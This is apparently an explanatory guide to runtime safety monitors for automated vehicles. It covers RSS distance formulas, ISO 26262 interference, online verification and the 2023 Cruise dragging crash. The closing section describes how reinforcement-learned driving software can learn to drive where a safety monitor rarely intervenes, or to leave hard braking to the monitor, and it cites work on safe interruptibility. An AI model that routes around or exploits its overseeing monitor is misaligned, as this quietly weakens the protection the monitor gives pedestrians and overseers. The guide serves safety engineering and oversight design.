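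Two channels will sometimes disagree, and with only two there is no majority. If either can stop the car, and each causes one needless stop every 10,000 km, the car will make about one every 5,000 km. If both must agree before the car stops, one channel that misses a hazard can prevent the stop, so the second channel no longer protects against a failure of the first.

This is the most expensive design. A channel that can only brake also stops the car in its lane, which is tolerable on a city street but dangerous on a motorway. To reach the hard shoulder, the channel needs a second steering motor and some perception of the next lane, so it can no longer be small.

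| Where the rule is | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Small enough to verify | Inputs the driving software does not control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or cost function | No, other goals can outweigh it | No | No for a learned model | No | Little, but no guarantee |
| Actuator limit | Yes | Yes, if the driving software cannot change the mode | Yes | Yes, wheel speed for example | Ignores everything outside the car |
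| Safety monitor | Yes, if no command can avoid it | Yes, if well separated | For Example A, not B | Only with its own sensors or raw data | Extra sensing and needless braking |
| Second channel | Yes, even if the main computer fails | Yes | Only if it does little more than brake | Yes | Duplicate sensors, power and brakes |

### Freedom from interference

A manufacturer may want to run the monitor and the driving software on one computer, because a second one costs money and uses power. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, allows this under conditions. It rates safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Software with no safety rating gets only ordinary quality management (QM). Favaro (2013) cites Part 9, clause 6, for the criteria under which components with different ratings may coexist.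 The central criterion is freedom from interference, which means a fault in the lower-rated component must not make the higher-rated one fail.

*AUTOSAR Functional Safety Do they rule each other out* (2014), a paper about a common software platform for cars, lists three areas in which engineers have to prevent or detect interference:

- Memory: a fault in the driving model could overwrite the monitor's assumed braking strength. Hardware that blocks each program from the other's memory prevents this.
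- Timing: the driving model could occupy the processor for 0.2 seconds while the monitor waits. Engineers can reserve time for the monitor and add a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback if the monitor is late.
- Exchange of information: a message may be lost, damaged or repeated. A repeated "lane clear" is the worst case because it looks valid. A counter in each message exposes the repeat, and a checksum exposes the damage.

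Besides a busy processor, *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms* lists two other timing problems: deadlocks, in which two programs wait for each other forever, and incorrect synchronisation. According to *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025), these are harder to rule out on the flexible platforms that run large driving models than on the older, fixed ones.

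An engineer who shows freedom from interference has shown most of what "tamperproof" requires. The remaining risk is that the driving software could alter the constraint through a legitimate channel, such as a setting it is supposed to write.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

No company knows how to make a large learned model meet a requirement such as "the car shall brake before it hits an obstacle" at ASIL D, the strictest rating, because nobody can trace the model's behaviour back to written requirements. Koopman and Wagner note in their slides that the requirements for learned software are implicit in its training data, and suggest run-time monitors built as traditional software with a high ASIL.

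ISO 26262 permits this through ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between independent parts. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. If one part performs the function and the other protects against its failures, the protecting part should get the higher rating. The monitor can then be rated ASIL D and the learned planner only QM for this requirement. The reasoning is that a dangerous path from the planner does no harm if the monitor always replaces it in time.

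Each part must be able to meet the original requirement on its own, and the argument often fails on this point. If the monitor detects only stationary obstacles, the planner must still meet the full ASIL D requirement for moving ones. If the monitor reads the planner's object list, the two parts are not independent. The safe controller and the brakes also need the high rating, because the monitor can act only through them.

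The argument also fails for dangers that arise without a fault. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that ISO 26262 addresses component faults, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that perform inadequately even when nothing has broken. For example, a lidar can work as specified and still get too weak a reflection from a black coat. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a monitor's ASIL D certificate about how often the monitor misses pedestrians in dark clothes.

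Because of such misses, safety still depends on the planner's quality. If the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 1,000 km and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, a dangerous path reaches the brakes and steering about once every million kilometres. If an update makes the planner propose dangerous paths ten times as often, one gets through about every 100,000 km, even though the monitor is unchanged. The interval would be shorter still if the monitor missed a larger share of the new errors than of the old ones.

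### Delays in metres at 20 m/s

A monitor can make the right decision too late. The table shows the delays for a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), from the moment an obstacle becomes visible until the brakes are fully applied. These delays are illustrative, and each manufacturer has to measure its own.

| Step | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: wait for the next lidar scan | 0.10 s | 2 m |
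| Checking: find the obstacle and compare it with the path | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Switching: hand over to the safe controller | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Brake build-up: pressure rises to its full value | 0.30 s | 6 m |
| Total | 0.50 s | 10 m |

The car then needs another 28.6 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so the monitor has to act when the obstacle is at least 38.6 metres away. This figure is slightly cautious because the car starts to slow while the pressure builds, which saves about 3 metres.

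The sensing delay varies most. Bansal and colleagues collected lidar measurements twice a second in their simulation. At that rate, the wait for a scan can reach 0.5 seconds, which raises the total delay to 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres of travel. Engineers often require a detection in several consecutive scans to keep the car from braking for a single false reflection. Requiring three scans instead of one adds 4 metres at ten scans a second and 20 metres at two.

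A specification should use the longest possible delays, not the averages. If the check usually takes 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes 0.2, the car travels 3 metres further on those occasions, which may well occur in crowded scenes, where the extra distance is most dangerous.

### What developers describe

Several companies have published descriptions of such designs since 2025. Nearly everything below is their own claim.

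Waymo uses a learned model to generate the vehicle's path and a separate onboard layer to check it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. As described, the layer meets the first condition, at least while trajectories keep arriving. But it is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is unlikely to be small enough to verify completely. According to the December 2025 description, the component that generates the trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation", and Waymo does not explain whether the layer can reject a bad trajectory when those signals are wrong.

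A month after Waymo published that description, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had given the wrong answer. An outsider cannot tell whether the layer did not check for school buses, missed the signals, or accepted the assistant's answer. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is good evidence about the whole vehicle, but not about the layer. To judge the layer, an assessor would need to know how often it intervened, how often it should have, and how often it was wrong.

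Waymo also has a commercial reason to recommend this design, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and notes that Waymo's argument raises the standard such rivals would have to meet.

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, says its Halos system places deterministic, rule-based functions beside an end-to-end model. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows safety guardrails and two possible outcomes, a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. This is essentially Simplex. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, has an end-to-end system with what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack". Rules are easier to verify than a learned checker, but a deterministic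 rule can still rely on data from a learned perception model, so a carmaker should ask where the guardrails' data comes from.

There is more independent evidence here, though most of it concerns the underlying platform. According to NVIDIA, the certification body TÜV SÜD certified its development process and an earlier operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D, which supports a claim that the computer can keep programs separate. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronics. The CLA also earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, partly for its active safety features. None of these results shows how many bad plans from the end-to-end model the guardrails catch. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* explains that an inspection laboratory checks how partners integrate the system, but the laboratory belongs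 to NVIDIA.

Mobileye, another supplier, builds redundancy into its sensing. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes independent sensing systems that run in parallel and check one another. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after an audit against the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, according to AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. The audit covers how the company manages safety, so it can't show that one sensing system would detect what another has missed.

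### How separate enforcement fails

The planner and the monitor may run on computers that look independent on a diagram but share a power supply, so one blown fuse disables both. A fault in a shared clock is harder to notice because both computers keep running. If the clock jumps by 0.2 seconds, both misplace a cyclist riding at 5 m/s by the same metre, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. Engineers have to search for such common causes one at a time, including shared connectors, cooling fans and software libraries.

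People also switch monitors off. Bansal and colleagues report that Perception Simplex can make a car drive much worse even when the learned software has no fault, because the monitor brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's way. Passenger complaints and rear-end collisions can then lead someone to raise a threshold, intending the change to be temporary. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber had disabled the test car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. A manufacturer can guard against this by making automated driving impossible while the monitor is off, and by treating every change to a threshold as a change to the constraint.

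The fallback may be dangerous too. Perception Simplex can only order a full stop. If a car is halfway through a lane change at 20 m/s when the monitor rejects its path, the safe controller may stop it across two lanes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions methods that check whether a fallback is feasible before the car starts a manoeuvre. With such a check, the monitor should approve a lane change only if the car could stop safely partway through.

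The last failure develops over years, as each needless stop gives engineers a reason to add an exception to the monitor, first for steam, then for plastic bags, then for low branches. To recognise all of these, the monitor needs a learned model, probably trained on the planner's data. The monitor has then become a second planner, and the company cannot verify either one.

Engineers can avoid this by keeping the original monitor small and adding a second, learned checker that can reject a path but can never approve one the small monitor has rejected. The learned checker can cause extra stops, which still need safe fallbacks, but it cannot weaken the constraint. Waymo's layer could fill this role well if it had a simpler monitor behind it.

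### Whether a simple monitor can judge a learned planner

Some engineers doubt the whole approach. A learned planner may slow down because a ball has rolled into the road and a child could follow, while a lidar monitor detects only a small object leaving the lane. A strict monitor will block good driving, such as a careful merge into dense traffic, but a lenient one will catch only gross errors. Burton and McDermid's "semantic gap" supports this doubt. People's intentions for a system are more varied than any explicit specification, so no set of rules can describe safe driving completely.

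The reply is that the monitor only has to check whether a path would break one stated limit, which is much easier than judging whether the path is good driving. Finding a good path through a junction means comparing thousands of possibilities, but checking whether one path leaves enough room to stop takes a few distances and some arithmetic. A monitor that has no model of balls or children can still brake for the child once she is in the road. This reply is convincing for Example A but weak for Example B, where the monitor has to interpret the scene before it can apply the limit.

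Bansal and colleagues tried to give the monitor a little more knowledge without losing the guarantee. Their monitor borrows lane positions from the learned software, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those in the next one. They prove that the guarantee survives if obstacle detection fails while lane detection works. If both fail, the probability that the planner's output is faulty becomes

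f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃,

where f₁ is the probability that the lane error affects the planner directly, f₂ that the obstacle error does, and f₃ that the lane error corrupts the monitor. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, this is 56 per cent. It would be 20 per cent if the monitor borrowed nothing and 92 per cent with no monitor.

Bansal and colleagues exclude the double failure from their guarantee, which is consistent but generous. They count two functions as independent if neither provides input to the other, so both may still depend on the same camera, and low sun could disable them together. Under the stricter definition used for "cannot be overridden", a monitor fails the condition on inputs if the driving software can determine which obstacles the monitor ignores. A company that wants fewer needless stops can give the monitor a better sensor and have it detect the lanes itself,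 or use the driving software's lane data and make a weaker claim.

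## Calculate what the constraint guarantees and what it depends on

A monitor that enforces Example A, the rule to keep enough distance to stop, compares the gap ahead with the gap the car needs. Its sensors measure the first, but engineers have to calculate the second from assumptions about the car's brakes and the driver in front. They can then prove that a car which responds correctly will not hit the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold.

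### The RSS following-distance formula

The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from swerving into it.

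For two cars in one lane, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The following car takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes fairly gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r: the speed of the following car (the one with the monitor);
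- v_f: the speed of the car ahead;
- ρ: the response time, from the moment the gap becomes too short until the brakes act;
- a: the most the following car can accelerate during the response time;
- b_own: the least braking that the following car will then apply;
- b_front: the most braking that the car ahead will apply.

The terms that contain ρ but not b_own give the distance the car covers before it brakes. The fraction with b_own is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last fraction is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

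Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_own = 4 m/s² and b_front = 8 m/s². The response time matches the total of the illustrative delays in the previous section. The formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

Because the car ahead brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments.

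The other part is an induction over the whole journey. When the gap first becomes too short, the following car has ρ seconds in which it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, while the gap remains too short, it must brake at no less than b_own and, if it stops, stay stopped. A crash can happen only after the gap has become too short, and this response prevents a crash each time the gap does, so the car never hits the car ahead, however long it drives.

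This version covers a single lane in which nobody reverses. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap suddenly drops from safe to far too short, and the single-lane proof doesn't apply. RSS has other rules for cases outside that proof. For two cars driving toward each other, it adds both cars' response and braking distances, since neither car is moving out of the other's way. On a narrow street where each travels at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before and 4 m/s² of braking for both, they need almost 41 metres between them. That distance is enough only if the other driver brakes too.

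When several cars are nearby, the monitor can separately calculate the acceleration limit each one requires and apply the lowest. Taking the minimum also resolved conflicts between sources of commands. Here it keeps the monitor small, because ten cars need ten short calculations instead of one large one.

### How the distance changes with the assumptions

Small changes in the parameters have large effects. Every row below keeps both cars at 20 m/s and changes one value from the example.

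| Assumption | Required gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

An engineer can almost halve the required gap by raising the following car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s². The proof is still valid, but it now depends on the brakes and tyres always delivering 6 m/s². If a wet road limits the following car to 4 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the following car can hit it at about 44 km/h.

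The assumption about the car ahead also fails if that car hits a stationary lorry, because it then stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. A car following at 40.4 metres, exactly the distance the formula requires, could then crash into it at about 51 km/h.

Engineers could avoid this by treating every car ahead as stationary, which gives the 65.4 metres in the last row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. Official values would also partly settle in advance any dispute over who caused a crash, which would benefit a company that sells driving systems.

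A specification that cites "the RSS distance" should therefore give the value of each parameter, the conditions in which that value applies, and the measurement behind it. The car's own braking should be measured with the car loaded and its tyres worn, on the worst road surface in its operational design domain.

### What IEEE 2846 standardises

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. It defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in safety-related models for an ADS (IEEE, 2022). The assumptions concern how other road users behave, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. RSS is one model that needs them, but a company can use a different model.

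To comply with IEEE 2846, a company must consider the listed assumptions, but it doesn't have to show that the values it chose are right. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose and validate values. The 2022 standard puts its methods for verifying that a model considers the assumptions in the informative part, so they are guidance rather than requirements.

According to the page of the IEEE working group that wrote it, IEEE 2846 does not cover perception or prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The page also lists an amendment, 2846a-2025, as awaiting publication, with the same exclusions. IEEE 2846 is useful to an assessor mainly as a checklist. For example, if a manufacturer has no figure for how hard the car ahead can brake, its proof is incomplete.

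### Verification while driving

The following-distance formula is too simple for a junction, where cars turn, cyclists cross and pedestrians step off the kerb. Researchers therefore have the car check its plans as it drives, which is called online verification. The 2023 survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* describes one method that estimates all the areas the automated vehicle and other road users could occupy.

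A planner usually plans around where a cyclist will probably be in two seconds. A verifier calculates her reachable set, which is every place she could be by then, given limits on her speed, acceleration and turning, and usually assuming that she obeys traffic rules. The verifier accepts a path only if the car could still leave it and stop safely without entering any area that another road user might occupy at that moment.

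*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how to keep such a stop available throughout a journey:

1. The car begins in a safe state, with a fail-safe path to a stop that the verifier has already checked.
2. The planner proposes a new path.
3. The verifier predicts the areas that others could occupy, as far ahead as the car needs to reach a safe state.
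4. If the car would still have a fail-safe path at the next step, it follows the new path.
5. If not, the planner adjusts its proposal and the verifier checks it again. If nothing passes, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous step.

This is an induction like the one in RSS, but the car renews it at every step with current data.

The researchers set the fail-safe path's braking at 4 m/s² in their evaluation, as a compromise. Gentle braking takes longer, so the verifier has to predict further ahead, and the reachable sets grow. For example, suppose the automated car and another car are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the other car could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s². The automated car needs 2.5 seconds to stop at 8 m/s², and by then the other car could be anywhere on a 31-metre stretch. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds, and the stretch grows to 100 metres. A car that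 plans comfortable emergency stops will therefore reject more paths and drive more conservatively.

Assuming that other road users obey the law shrinks these sets again. If the verifier assumes that the other driver keeps to a limit of 20 m/s, the stretch after 5 seconds falls from 100 metres to 75. But then the proof doesn't cover a driver who speeds or a pedestrian who crosses against a red signal. Engineers can reduce this gap by dropping the assumption for anyone who is already breaking a rule.

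A verifier can also allow for people the sensors cannot detect by assuming that a pedestrian might be behind a parked van. The engineers have to choose how fast this pedestrian can move. If they assume she can sprint into the road, the car has to crawl past every van. Assuming she can only walk lets the car go somewhat faster, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a child who runs out.

More recent work applies the check to different kinds of driving software. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe path with it. The verifier checks the fail-safe path against the worst-case positions of other road users, so the planned path can be less cautious. *SanDRA* (2025) verifies a large language model's decisions online and, in parallel, calculates fail-safe solutions that end in a state that stays safe indefinitely.

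*SanDRA* uses the full sets of what other vehicles could do to prevent collisions, but only their most likely paths to remove options that would break traffic rules. The guarantee on traffic rules can therefore fail when another driver does something unusual but legal, so a manufacturer can claim less for it than for the guarantee against collisions. A constraint such as Example B, the school-bus rule, would have the weaker guarantee.

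### Correct code, an enforced constraint and a safe vehicle

A company that says "We have proved that our car keeps a safe distance" may have shown that the monitor's code is correct, that the vehicle enforces the constraint, or that the constraint makes the vehicle safe. Each claim depends on everything the previous one depends on, and more.

| Claim | Meaning for Example A | Evidence | What the next claim also needs |
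|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code is correct | The code orders braking whenever the gap in its input is too short | Mathematical proof and code tests | The code runs on time, no command avoids it, and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² |
| The constraint is enforced | The car brakes as required whenever the gap in the monitor's input is too short | Deliberate faults, timing measurements, brake tests | The input matches the road, others behave as assumed, and braking is the right response |
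| The constraint makes the vehicle safe | The risk of harm is acceptable on real roads | A safety case for the whole vehicle | |

The proof about code can be very strong. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software controls continuous motion. The researchers proved that cars following the model do not collide along the lane. They then converted the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, so the guarantee also applies to the code. If a test of code from an unproved model produces a collision, they can trace it to an error in the model.

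This removes mistakes such as a wrong sign or a forgotten case, but the proof applies only to a car that moves as the equations describe. The researchers also derived monitors to measure how well the simulated cars agree with the model. A manufacturer would have to repeat that comparison with its own car.

Correct code alone doesn't ensure that the constraint is enforced, so engineers also need the separation, timing and brake tests described in the previous section. For example, if the processor sometimes takes 0.5 seconds longer than planned, the actual ρ is 1 second rather than 0.5. The code still calculates the formula correctly, but with the wrong ρ, so a car that keeps 40.4 metres is 16 metres too close.

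The last step is much larger because it depends on several conditions. The driver ahead has to brake no harder than assumed, and braking has to be the right response, which it might not be on a level crossing. The constraint also has to cover the danger, and a rule about the gap ahead doesn't protect a cyclist beside a turning car. Most importantly, the monitor's input has to describe the road accurately.

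### A pedestrian who is missing from the monitor's input

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the lane 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the monitor's sensors miss her but detect a parked bus 80 metres ahead. The formula requires a gap of 65.4 metres to a stationary object. Because the bus is farther away than that, the monitor lets the car continue. The car hits the pedestrian even though the code is correct and the vehicle enforces the constraint.

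A missed object is worse than an inaccurate measurement because engineers cannot add a margin for an object that is not in the data. They can allow for measurement errors by increasing the required gap. If a radar's distance measurement can be wrong by 2 metres, they add 2 metres. If it can report a car ahead as travelling at 20 m/s when its true speed is 18 m/s, they add almost 5 metres.

The usual remedy is a second detection channel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object, and much depends on the word "independent". In the following illustrative example, a miss means that a channel fails to report a pedestrian in time for the car to stop. The main channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor's own channel misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are fully independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in

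10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million encounters.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the main channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor's channel, such as low sun or a pedestrian whom a van almost completely hides. The joint rate is

p₁ · [c + (1 − c) · p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and c is the share of the main channel's misses with a common cause. With p₁ = 0.0001, p₂ = 0.001 and c = 0.05, the result is about 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. This is 51 times the rate for independent channels. A fleet with a million such encounters a day would go from one joint miss every ten days to about five every day, although many of those pedestrians would get out of the way.

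The formula also shows that a second sensor of a different kind is usually a better purchase than a more accurate version of the same sensor. A monitor channel that misses a tenth as many pedestrians reduces the joint rate by less than 2 per cent, because almost all the joint misses have a common cause. Cutting c from 5 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the joint rate by more than three-quarters.

Measuring c is hard because engineers first have to collect cases in which the main channel missed a pedestrian. Even if the monitor's channel detected the pedestrian in every case, they would need 59 cases to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that c is below 5 per cent. If the main channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, collecting 59 misses takes about 590,000 encounters, and someone has to establish from another source that a pedestrian was there.

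The same weakness affects a larger claim in the RSS paper. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving and say that, with their method of combining sensors, about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to support this. Two subsystems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. If 5 per cent of their failures had a common cause, they would fail together about once in 630,000 hours, roughly 1,600 times as often. Most such failures would not kill anyone, but the saving in test data depends almost entirely on independence.

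### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash in San Francisco, discussed earlier, is the best-documented case of a built-in response that acted on wrong information. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company dealt with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. It filed both reports with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and disputes some of their conclusions.

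The Cruise car, with nobody inside, waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
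| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
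| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres further on |

The software made a questionable choice well before the crash. While the pedestrian was in the car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed, to about 22 km/h, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also calculated paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possible collision when planning the car's own path.

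Exponent calculated that the car would just have avoided contact if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds earlier, which would have required it to react without delay when she landed. A car whose monitor had the 0.5-second delay from the earlier example, and which braked at 7 m/s², would still have hit her, at about 21 km/h instead of 30. To avoid her, that car would have had to slow down when the Nissan struck her in the next lane.

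After the collision, the car could either stay put or pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem selected the response based on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over after a minor side collision is reasonable, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash.

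According to Exponent, the subsystem's track of the object it had hit didn't match the pedestrian's real position, and the subsystem classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, so even this order should have kept it still. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. The car drove on only because both the object track and the map were wrong.

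A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car reached 12 km/h while dragging her. It stopped because the software measured a growing difference between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the other wheels, and treated this as a fault in the car, without identifying that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

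Remote assistants could not have prevented it. The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so it was already pulling over when they connected, within about five seconds of the collision.

### What the investigators found

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. It also concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because a car that started braking at that moment would have had 2.9 seconds and needed 0.78.

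Koopman objects that Exponent compares the car with either a human driver or a machine, whichever is more favourable. He also notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The parts worked as their designers intended, so the danger falls under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said its update would have kept the car stationary. The whole fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so it could easily have driven twice as far without the company discovering the problem.

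The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. Its investigators analysed 2,759 reports, including 1,113 that involved a conflict with a pedestrian (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Five of these conflicts were collisions, three of which involved injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer operated. Its summary quotes Cruise's own statement about the effect of the update, which is weak evidence that the new response would work in a different crash.

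Regulators also had trouble learning what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video and left officials to ask questions. In three of them, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. According to Cruise employees, the company discussed the dragging that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, which saw the full video without such problems. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits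 on 24 October.

Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. A separate settlement with the utilities commission cost it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. An authority can hardly correct a dangerous response it has not heard about, so an assessor should ask for complete vehicle logs after a crash as well as the company's account.

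### A stop rule that needs less information

After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its trouble classifying the woman did not affect the response. But the choice of response still depended on her location, which the software took from tracking data that was least reliable at the moment of impact. Koopman notes that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar.

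Example C, the rule that keeps a vehicle stopped after a crash, can avoid this dependence if it applies to every collision. The Cruise car detected that it had hit something and misidentified only the type of collision. A monitor that holds the brakes after any impact until a person has looked around and under the car doesn't have to determine where the impact was, what the car hit, or where the lane ends.

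Such a rule would leave cars blocking the road after harmless bumps. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred to pull over because its stranded cars had already been heavily criticized for blocking traffic, but he still considers a short wait for remote staff justified. The rule also depends on the car detecting that a collision has happened. An accelerometer can detect a hard impact without cameras or maps, but a car that rolls slowly against someone lying in the road may jolt no more than it would over a pothole.

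## Train the driving software so that it does not work against the constraint

A proof about following distance holds only while the monitor's input describes the road, and the driving software affects that input by choosing where the car goes. Many developers train this software partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it over many trips to increase a numerical score called the reward. If the monitor's interventions lower the reward, training favours any behaviour that reduces them. The software may learn to drive more safely, or it may just learn to keep the car away from places where the monitor works well. In the second case, the constraint still holds on every trip but protects fewer people. This can happen even if the software has no intentions and no representation of the monitor.

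### Two routes and a monitor that sometimes stops the car

Suppose a driverless taxi is learning to drive from a station to a hospital. It can take a side street, which earns 7 points, or the main street, which has a pedestrian crossing. At the crossing, the taxi can drive on and earn 10 points, or wait and earn 2 because it arrives late. On half of the main-street trips, the monitor detects someone near the crossing and makes the taxi wait. The side street is no safer, but parked vans there hide pedestrians from the monitor's sensors, so the monitor almost never intervenes.

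If the stops count toward the reward, the main street earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, and the taxi learns to take the side street. The monitor still brakes for every obstacle it detects, but the taxi now drives where the monitor detects the fewest. If the training method instead scores the main street as though the monitor had never stepped in, the street is worth 10 points, and the taxi learns to take it.

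Interventions can also raise the reward. Suppose the developers deduct a point whenever the driving software brakes hard, to make the ride comfortable, but forget to deduct one when the monitor does. Software that leaves hard braking to the monitor then scores better than software that brakes hard itself.

### Safe interruptibility

The example adapts one from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), in which an operator has to carry a warehouse robot indoors when it rains. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. A single term in the learner's update rule can determine whether it has this property.

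Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action actually taken in the next situation)

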